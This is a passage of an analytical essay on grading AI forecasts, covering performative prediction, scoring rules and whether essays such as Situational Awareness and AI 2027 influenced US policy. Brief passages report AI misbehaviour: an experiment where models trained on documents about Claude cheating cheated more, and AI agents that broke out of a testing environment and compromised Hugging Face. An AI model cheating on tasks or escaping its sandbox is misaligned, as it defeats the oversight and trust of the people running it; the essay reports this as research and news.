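| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.80 |
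| 25% | 35% | 0.24 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 | 35% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 |

When the forecast encourages a race, the honest forecast gets the worst expected score. The forecast now affects both parts of that score, the inaccuracy (p − q)² and the unpredictability q(1 − q). Publishing 100% adds 0.04 to the inaccuracy but cuts the unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.16, because a race with an 80% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

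The forecaster in this example scores equally well with 0% and 100%, although publishing 0% leaves a race unlikely and publishing 100% makes it probable. In the bank-run example, only 100% gets the best expected score. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, a newspaper that publishes 100% makes a run about 95% likely and can expect a Brier score of 0.05, while the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% would each get 0.09. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore publish 100%, even though this would probably destroy the bank.

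When the forecast is a warning, honesty earns the best score, but that score is 0.25, no better than saying 50% to everything. A forecaster who wants to prevent the race should publish 100%, because that lowers the chance of a race the most, to 20%. The expected score for that forecast is 0.80, which is tied for the worst in the table.

### How much influence does it take?

These examples assume a very large influence, since each extra point in the forecast moves the true probability by 0.6 points. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a biased coin that can show what happens when the influence is weaker. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if the forecaster says 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.1 points. The honest forecast is 72.2%. A forecast of 75% gets the best expected score, although the true chance is then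 only 72.5%. The exaggeration improves the expected score by less than 0.001.

If the influence is linear, as in these examples, the best-scoring forecast is always 0% or 100% when each percentage point added to the forecast raises the event's probability by more than half a point. When the effect is far smaller, exaggeration gains little. At a tenth of a point, Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that the best-scoring forecast is never wrong by more than five points.

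Graders can use the ordinary Brier score for most technical predictions. *AI 2027*, for example, is unlikely to have had much effect on how well models did on SWE-bench. Its predictions about governments are more likely to have influenced the outcome, because one official who takes an essay seriously might change what a government does.

### What the mathematicians have proved

Perdomo and colleagues mainly studied computer models that make the same kind of prediction repeatedly. For example, a bank's model may predict that a borrower will default, so the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it helped to create would leave it unchanged. A model is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have scored better, when each is scored on the outcomes it would have helped to create. For a published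 probability, the stable forecast is the honest one and the optimal forecast has the best score. These can differ, as in the coin example.

They also proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the world reacts mildly enough and the scoring formula has the right shape. In the first race example, a forecaster who starts at 20% and keeps correcting for what happens moves to 32%, 39%, 44% and so on toward 50%. In the warning example, one who starts at 80% moves to 32%, then 61%, then 44%, and an observer could mistake those swings for indecision. If the public reacted more strongly, making the chance of a race 1 − p, the forecaster would alternate between 80% and 20% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reaches a form of stability without the earlier restrictions. All these methods need many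 similar events to learn from, but there will be only one AI race.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues later proved that every strictly proper rule gives a dishonest forecast the best score in some situations where exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

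For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. However, any rule that does this provably makes the stakes vary enormously with the probability reported. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half.

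When a question has three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will match the probabilities it produces. Many strategic questions have at least three outcomes, such as whether America leads, China leads or the two reach an agreement. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts differed from the probabilities they produced by an average distance of 0.10.

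*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) tries to get around these limits by scoring several experts against one another, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. An expert who makes the world more predictable then gains nothing, because the task becomes easier for everyone. In the first race example, suppose Ann publishes 100%, which raises the chance of a race to 80%. Bob, whom nobody reads, can beat her by saying 80%. But if he doesn't notice her influence and says 50%, she beats him. Hudson's main proof concerns experts who advise a decision maker on several options and who all know the true probabilities.

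Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the event's unpredictability, so that the forecaster's score depends only on accuracy. If n similar events follow the same forecast p, and a share s of them happen, the penalty is

(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. In the first race example, the honest forecaster has an expected penalty of zero and the one who says 100% has an expected penalty of 0.04, so the honest forecast scores better. With a single event, however, n − 1 is zero and the score can't be calculated.

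Their other remedy is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. In the Covid example, a surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements remain true after they are published. This means a correct forecast exists, but they prove that ordinary scoring rules may still reward lying, much as in decision markets.

Perdomo's 2025 paper reaches a more optimistic result. Forecasters who can choose partly at random can always find well-calibrated forecasts, even where a small change in the forecast abruptly changes the public's reaction. In the Covid example, they could choose randomly between 49% and 51%, and a surge would follow about half the time, roughly matching the average forecast. But these forecasts wouldn't help people tell which waves would turn into surges. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass very demanding calibration tests and still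 explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Grading against the world without the forecast

If publishing a forecast might have changed the outcome, a grader should try to score the forecast against what would have happened had it not been published. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes between what happens when people use a computer system's predictions to guide decisions and what would have happened without the system.

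Suppose two essayists each publish a forecast of an 80% chance of a race. The first encourages a race, which raises the chance from 30% to 68%. The second warns against one, which lowers the chance from 80% to 32%.

| | Chance without the essay | Chance with it | Expected score in the real world | Expected score without the essay's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay encourages a race | 30% | 68% | 0.23 | 0.46 |
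| Essay warns against it | 80% | 32% | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The ordinary score makes the first essayist look much better, although the second had judged the original situation perfectly.

This method is fair only if the forecaster meant to describe what would happen if nobody acted on the warning. Early in the Covid pandemic, Imperial College published projections that millions would die without social distancing. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* explains that the projections no longer matched reality after governments acted. Comparing them with the actual number of deaths would test a claim that Imperial never made. Forecasters who write "this will happen" should say whether they have allowed for their readers' reactions.

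Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened if a forecast had not been published, though this is difficult. Michael Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) describes several methods. Experimenters have told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had high potential, then compared those pupils' results with their classmates'. Where experiments are impossible, researchers can look for natural experiments or use earlier data. Economic historians, for example, test whether a bank's finances before a panic predicted its failure. If not, a self-fulfilling run becomes a plausible explanation.

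For AI forecasts, a grader could look at prediction-market prices just before and after an essay appeared, or at forecasts that well-informed people made privately beforehand. Short-term forecasts also help, because governments have little time to react to them. These methods are rough, and a price can move for other reasons on the same day.

Sometimes no estimate is possible. A doctor may predict that a patient in a coma will not recover, and therefore withdraw life support. The patient will then die whether or not the prediction was right, so the death is not evidence that it was. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that doctors in this position get no sign when they have made a mistake. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the patient's fate, from "operative" ones, where the patient would have died anyway, but researchers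 cannot easily tell the two apart.

A grader of a forecast about an AI race may be in the same position, because nobody can observe what the United States would have done without the essays. The grader should publish the ordinary score, say that the influence is unknown and give a range of expected scores. If the chance of a race without the first essay could have been anywhere from 30% to 68%, the expected score for the 80% forecast is between 0.46 and 0.23. The first score is much worse than a coin flip's and the second is slightly better, so the grader should not claim to know how good the forecast was.

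### "My warning prevented it"

Once graders allow for a forecast's influence on the outcome, a forecaster can use it to explain away any miss. For example, someone who predicted an AI race that never happened can claim that the warning prevented it.

A forecaster who makes this claim usually has to assume that the original forecast was correct. Take the second essayist, who believes that the warning cut the chance of a race from 80% to 32%. If no race happens, the chance that the warning prevented one is

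(0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 71%.

A sceptic might agree that the warning cut the risk by the same proportion, but think it fell from 10% to 4%. On those numbers, the chance that the warning prevented a race, given that none took place, is 0.06/0.96, or about 6%. The two sides agree on the warning's proportional effect and on the outcome, but they disagree about how much credit the warning deserves because they disagree about the original risk, which the grader was trying to find out.

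The forecaster therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as signs that preparations for a race were under way before the warning and stopped soon after it. Records from the time should also show that the people in charge read the warning, changed their plans because of it, and had no other strong reason to change them. A politician's praise for an essay is weaker evidence, because politicians often cite whatever supports a decision they have already made.

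The best evidence would come from comparing places where people acted on the warning with similar places where they did not. Merton argued this way about American trade unions that excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. He argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and pointed out that strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

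Publishing separate probabilities in advance, as with a slowdown, would also make the claim more credible. A forecaster who never said that people might heed the warning should receive the ordinary score, perhaps with a note that this score may be too harsh.

The same standard applies to claims of success and to the normal-technology camp. If Narayanan and Kapoor persuaded companies to adopt AI more cautiously, they would have partly caused slow adoption, which would make it weaker evidence that they had understood the technology.

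### Forecasts as training data

Forecasts about AI might also influence AI itself. Language models learn from text on the internet, so a model trained on many stories about AI turning against people might learn to behave that way. Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, writing as TurnTrout, raised this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He later added that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the idea "pretty hypothetical".

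*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project's July 2025 reply, argues that later training, in which developers reward the behavior they want, shapes a model's values much more than the text it was first trained on. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained Claude on fake documents describing how often Claude cheated on tasks. That version cheated more, but ordinary later training removed most of the effect. The reply adds that worried companies can filter their training data, and that "anything we write is a drop in the ocean".

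A later experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters weakens the first argument somewhat. Training on more text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and further training reduced the effect without eliminating it. But any single scenario is still a tiny share of the training data, so a grader marking *AI 2027* can safely ignore this channel.

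## Did the race essays bring about the policies they predicted?

A few weeks after Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, the critic Gideon Futerman accused him of helping to create the danger he described. Aschenbrenner had presented a government AGI project and a struggle with China as coming anyway. Futerman thought the project was unlikely unless people like Aschenbrenner persuaded the government that national survival depended on it.

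Futerman relied on a theory from international relations called securitization, which holds that a danger becomes a security matter when somebody with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Measures that would normally be unthinkable then become acceptable. Futerman gives the example of a power station near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the station, but if a missile killed only five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

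Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and six of "humanity". He also drew on a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and the ozone hole. Sears found that great powers tended not to cooperate against threats they saw mainly as a matter of national survival.

The theory requires the audience to agree, so one test is whether someone in government encountered Aschenbrenner's argument and acted on it. Futerman himself was unsure how seriously anyone outside the AI safety community took Aschenbrenner, and noted that an *Economist* article about "situational awareness" did not mention his name.

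*AI 2027* tries to head off the same accusation. Its introduction describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". Footnote 4 adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that the AI Futures Project is emphatically not doing this and "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". This is good evidence of what the project intended, but a reader can still take a warning about a race as a reason to speed up.

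### When a forecast could start a race

Whether a forecast can start a race depends on what each side would gain by racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country that wants the most points should race whatever it expects its rival to do, since racing gets it 4 points instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. On these assumptions, an essay predicting a race would not change whether either country races.

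Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this view exaggerates the benefits of racing and underrates its dangers, including the winner losing control of its own AI. Suppose that racing alone is therefore worth only 2.5 points (an invented number). A country that puts the chance of its rival racing at r can expect 2.5(1 − r) + 2r points from racing and 3(1 − r) from holding back, so it should race only if r is above 20%. An essay that raised officials' estimate of r from 10% to 30% could lead them to race, and if the rival government reasoned in the same way, the essay would help cause the race it predicted.

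### The trail from the essays to Washington

Aschenbrenner's essays reached people close to power. They went viral, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Ivanka Trump posted about them, though she had no official role. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the essays have "reportedly been influential in US policy circles", but they name no official whom the essays influenced. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on protecting American AI research from Chinese spies, comes closer to supporting Futerman's charge. It credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years.

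| Date | Event | Link to *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ivanka Trump posts about the essays | Direct, but she held no office |
| November 2024 | A commission advising Congress recommends a Manhattan Project-like AGI program | Timing and resemblance. The commissioner who proposed it gave other reasons |
| 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds a Biden-era rule on chip exports | None. Aschenbrenner expected tighter controls |
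| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Timing and race language. Its main policies differ from his |
| 2026 | The director of national intelligence becomes White House AI czar | Timing only |
| September 2026 | Trump declares that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Timing only |
| October 2026 | The Treasury secretary says America will propose an AI incident warning system with China | None. This is a step toward cooperation |

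The recommendation that looks most like Aschenbrenner's work came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024, five months after he published. The commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. But Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea, and he did not mention Aschenbrenner when he explained why. He said he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead.

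The essays may have had an effect even though Kuiken didn't mention them, because the published interview was an edited excerpt and contains no question about where he got the idea. Still, crediting Aschenbrenner requires better evidence than a resemblance, since a participant has given a different account. Kuiken also expected the government to sign contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the Apollo program, which is milder than a merger of the leading labs.

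The commission's report shows little sign of Aschenbrenner's influence. In 793 pages it mentions AGI only a few times, always where it recommends the race. It offers no evidence that China was trying to build AGI, though commissioners who had studied *Situational Awareness* could have drawn on its 165 pages of argument. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

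Congress had not created such a program by December 2026. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did become government policy, and its title includes "Winning the Race", but the White House was describing a contest for customers. Aschenbrenner's race ends when one side gets superintelligence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan aims for "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology. It calls for fewer regulations, faster data center construction and more government purchases of AI. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

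The steps in 2026 are no closer to the Manhattan Project-style effort that Aschenbrenner forecast. Defense One describes the job of the intelligence chief given charge of AI policy as leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, although putting an intelligence chief in that role sounds like something he would have predicted. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported friction between the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over who should handle AI. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave, taking scarce technical expertise with him.

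### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner might also have helped his forecasts come true by investing in the industries he had said would have to grow. Soon after publishing, he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which had about $1.5 billion under management by October 2025. It invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers. If enough investors did the same, those industries could raise money more cheaply and build faster.

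The fund was too small to do much of this directly. Its $1.5 billion was 0.15% of the $1 trillion a year that Aschenbrenner had predicted for AI investment, and Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous shareholders, so the fund added less than $1.5 billion to construction. Aschenbrenner may have persuaded other investors, but they could also see how fast AI companies' revenue was growing, and nobody has separated the two effects.

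The fund gave Aschenbrenner a financial stake in his forecasts, but it is not evidence that he changed anyone's policy.

### What Washington already believed

Much of what Aschenbrenner supposedly caused had happened before he wrote. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. So people in government had heard the Manhattan Project comparison seven years before Aschenbrenner made it.

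In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. *Wired* traced them to a few officials, including Ben Buchanan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also links Buchanan to the controls.

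Daniel Kokotajlo predicted these export controls in a 2021 story, and they followed within about 14 months. It is far more likely that he noticed where policy was already heading than that his story caused the controls. Timing alone is similarly weak evidence that Aschenbrenner brought about the commission's recommendation.

Axios found that Trump, like Biden before him, regarded beating China to superhuman AI as an existential battle. The two administrations disagreed about most of AI policy, so their agreement on this point suggests that the belief had causes beyond one set of essays.

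### The companies' part

Companies had been using the race to argue for policies they wanted since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how this became a standard argument against regulation from 2022 onward. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI, which had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

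The AI Action Plan's link to AI companies is better documented than its link to Aschenbrenner. In March 2025, four months before the plan came out, OpenAI and Google both sent written advice on it to the government officials writing it. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and, by Transformer's count, mentioned China more than 30 times. The plan included faster data center construction and more government use of AI, both of which OpenAI had requested. This doesn't prove that the advice shaped the plan, because officials may have wanted those things already.

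One way to separate the lobbyists' influence from Aschenbrenner's is to look at policies on which they disagreed. They agreed about China and data centers, so the government's decisions there could be due to either or neither. But Aschenbrenner wanted tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such controls "misguided", and the administration sided with Nvidia.

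This comparison makes lobbying look like the stronger influence, with two reservations. First, the companies were not united, since Anthropic unsuccessfully asked the Trump administration to keep the export controls. Second, the article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, was involved in these events under its old name, Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China.

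### Did America invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the story of a US-China race to decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misdescribes China and could also make itself true. The Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, sets out much of the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about getting existing industries to use AI and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a serious national AGI project would require.

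Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Participants at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against picturing a simple or symmetric race, because China puts more weight on spreading AI through its economy. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still found that China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

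The best reply is that China may be holding back because it has too few chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's strategy suits its strengths. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on ever-larger models. If so, American export controls are part of the reason China isn't racing, and its restraint doesn't show that the fear behind those controls was baseless. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh himself as finding it "plausible" that the leader in AI could at some point keep its advantage indefinitely.

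Aschenbrenner can also point out that he wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes" and never said China had started. That makes his forecast more defensible than Helberg's statement to Reuters, which was about the present and for which the commission's report gave no evidence.

The reply rebuts the view that China has no wish to compete. It doesn't show that China had a state project for America to race against, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has the better evidence on that narrower point. A secret project is possible, but it would need an enormous amount of computing power, which is hard to hide.

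There is also some evidence that American talk of an AI race affects China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan. She recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the kind of evidence that would support Futerman's charge, but it is a single remark, and it concerns the government's plan rather than Aschenbrenner's essays.

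Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument weakens the case against Aschenbrenner in particular. If Americans talked themselves into a race, they started in 2017, and Aschenbrenner joined in after the main export controls were in force.

### AI 2027 and the slowdown that has not happened

If *AI 2027* influenced policy as its authors wanted, it should have slowed the race. Its most powerful known reader, Vice President JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

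Vance did not dismiss the idea of a pause, but he gave the same reason for hesitating as the characters in *AI 2027* who want to press on. He had already warned a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. The interview shows that he read *AI 2027* but not that it changed his mind in either direction.

By September 2026, senators were taking the danger of uncontrolled AI much more seriously. Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September is weak evidence that *AI 2027* succeeded, because the scenario had been public for almost 18 months by then and there was a more recent cause. In July, AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026)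 reported a Senate investigation of OpenAI on 10 September. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that Senator Sanders had arranged the briefing for the following week. One of the speakers was Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

The testimony supports this explanation. Kokotajlo's five-minute talk, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), repeatedly returned to Hugging Face and never mentioned *AI 2027*. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research, thanked the subcommittee's leaders for taking "the issue of rogue AI seriously". *AI 2027* may well have helped Kokotajlo get his invitation, and it may have helped some senators make sense of the incident. But without the incident, there might not have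 been a hearing.

*AI 2027* deserves more credit for predicting this reaction than for causing it. In the scenario, a whistleblower leaks a memo in October 2027 showing that a company's AI appears to be working against it, and Congress responds with subpoenas. The real investigation came about a year earlier and followed an actual breakout. But the scenario was right that politicians would act once there was a frightening example.

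As for what Congress has adopted, the answer is nothing that slows frontier AI.

| Proposal | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A bill, unveiled in September |
| Much greater transparency about AI companies and their rogue agents | Recommended by Kokotajlo |
| Cutting the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research from about half to, say, 10% | Recommended by Kokotajlo |
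| An AI incident warning system with China | Announced as a proposal in October |

The ban is the most drastic of these. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had presented it. Global News also reported this in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, and its headline connected the ban to the rogue agents. Earlier that month, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, had found politicians busy with almost everything except passing AI bills. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, described the interview in which Bessent announced the warning system. In that interview, Bessent also criticized people who raise alarms without offering solutions, so he doesn't sound persuaded by *AI 2027*.

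Kokotajlo told the senators that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but had not meaningfully done so. He suggested that if they ever did, progress toward automating AI research would slow down. Five weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. There was no slowdown up to December 2026, so if the predicted takeoff fails to happen in 2027, it will take new evidence to show that the warning in *AI 2027* prevented it.

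### Officials who thought AGI was far away

The normal-technology camp should face the same test, because its ideas also resemble government policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". When David Sacks argued against regulation in August 2025, he also cited slower progress than the AGI-race camp had predicted. Transformer explains that this view supports the administration's chip policy, because if AGI isn't close, there is less reason to deny China chips and more reason to sell American technology to everybody.

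That emphasis on diffusion resembles the argument Narayanan and Kapoor had made only months earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*. But neither Krishnan's remark nor the administration's stated case for exports refers to them, and there are simpler explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many of its users, and Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. The Chinese planning agency's comparison of AI with electricity is even closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's language, but that isn't evidence that they influenced Beijing, whose AI+ Initiative follows the model of a 2015 internet policy.

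The officials also drew conclusions that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. By their standards, one weak model could not have "proven" anything, and their advice to make society more resilient is different from removing rules. An official could use their view of AI's speed to justify ignoring the rest of their advice. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be responsible for the policy only in the weak sense that *AI 2027* is responsible for someone who reads it and decides to race.

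If Narayanan and Kapoor did influence the administration, they may have made their own forecast less likely to come true. They expect AI adoption to take decades, and a government that pushes companies and agencies to adopt AI quickly is trying to shorten that time.

### How much credit is due

Nobody can measure Aschenbrenner's influence on the commission, but simple arithmetic shows what the argument is about. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the commission would recommend an AGI project if he had never written, and a 50% chance given that he had. The probability that he made the difference is then

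(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%.

Someone who thinks he raised the chance from 10% to 50% would put the probability that he caused the outcome at 80%. The lower figure looks more reasonable, because Kuiken gave his own reasons and the idea had been circulating since at least 2017. Drafts or emails showing that the commissioners had passed the essays around would justify a higher figure.

The government has not started the AGI project Aschenbrenner predicted, so graders don't yet have to judge how much he helped cause it. Futerman accused him of promoting a self-fulfilling prophecy, but there is little sign so far that he influenced the outcome, and graders can score his prediction in the ordinary way when its deadline passes. If the government does start a project in 2027 or 2028, they will have to look at the evidence again. They should look first at what officials were reading and what rogue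 AI agents had recently done.

Aschenbrenner can claim some credit for foreseeing that national security officials would take more interest in AI, though the trend was visible when he wrote. He gets no credit for predicting tighter chip controls, because policy went the other way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can claim a good forecast of how Congress would react to a frightening incident. Narayanan and Kapoor never forecast which policies governments would adopt, so officials' agreement with them about AGI does not count as a successful forecast.

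## Which methods make forecasts of this kind gradable?

Most people who have graded forecasts about AI strategy had to invent the test after reading the forecast. A few forecasters have published their predictions with a way to grade them, and by December 2026 several had results.

### Yearly predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following year's edition marks each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, gives a short reason, and leaves the original wording unchanged.

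The forecasters made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. Their success rate is 48% with no credit for partials, 57% with half credit and 67% with full credit. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partials, so the rate for that year could be 20%, 45% or 70%. The forecasters publish both the strict and half-credit rates, and they tell readers to be suspicious of partials because they grade their own predictions.

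A grade of "partial" can mean that the predicted event happened on the wrong scale, that a different company did it, or that a number fell just short. Half credit treats all of these alike. Also, if a grader entered a partial as 0.5 in the Brier formula, a forecaster who had said 50% would get a perfect score of 0 for an event that didn't quite happen.

The bigger weakness is that the predictions have no probabilities. The paper argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions were of unusual events, but readers can't tell how unusual. If each event had a 25% chance, the expected number of hits would be about 17, and 33 would be superb. If each had a 60% chance, the expected number would be about 41, and 33 would be poor.

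The record also provides little evidence about how well government actions can be forecast. Among the predictions from 2018 to 2024, those about industry did best (75% with half credit) and those about geopolitics and investment did worst (38% each), but only four were about geopolitics and six about policy. In 2018, the authors predicted that the US-China trade war would explicitly include access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms within a year. This happened around 2022, and they count the prediction as a miss because they hold that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

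### Pairs of easy and hard tasks

Ajeya Cotra gave probabilities for her ten 2026 forecasts, which she reviewed that August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five areas, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one.

| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
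| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as one of her favorites | Not done |
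| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Cotra said that her prediction about the paper had been wrong. Several people objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she concluded that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

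This item could change her grade a lot. If AI manages all five easy tasks by the end of the year and none of the other hard ones, her average Brier score will be 0.04 with the paper counted as not done and 0.10 with it counted as done. She could have avoided the problem by asking separately whether AI would prove a result of that quality and whether an editor would accept its write-up.

Pairing an easy task with a hard one shows roughly how far AI has progressed, provided the two differ enough in difficulty. Cotra thinks her two video tasks were too close. Judging the tasks was also harder than it looks from the table. In the Planned Obsolescence post that introduced the forecasts in January, she expected some tasks to be too expensive to test, and said she would then rely on friends who understand current AI. The birthday party was one such task, since an AI might be able to organize one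 but nobody had documented it.

The same January post includes numerical forecasts that take much less judgment to grade. Cotra's median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning roughly $118 billion a year by late 2026, so that median looks good. Her forecasts about software did worse. Less than two months after making them, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she thought they were much too conservative.

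### Surveys with fixed questions

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast a set of numbers for the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
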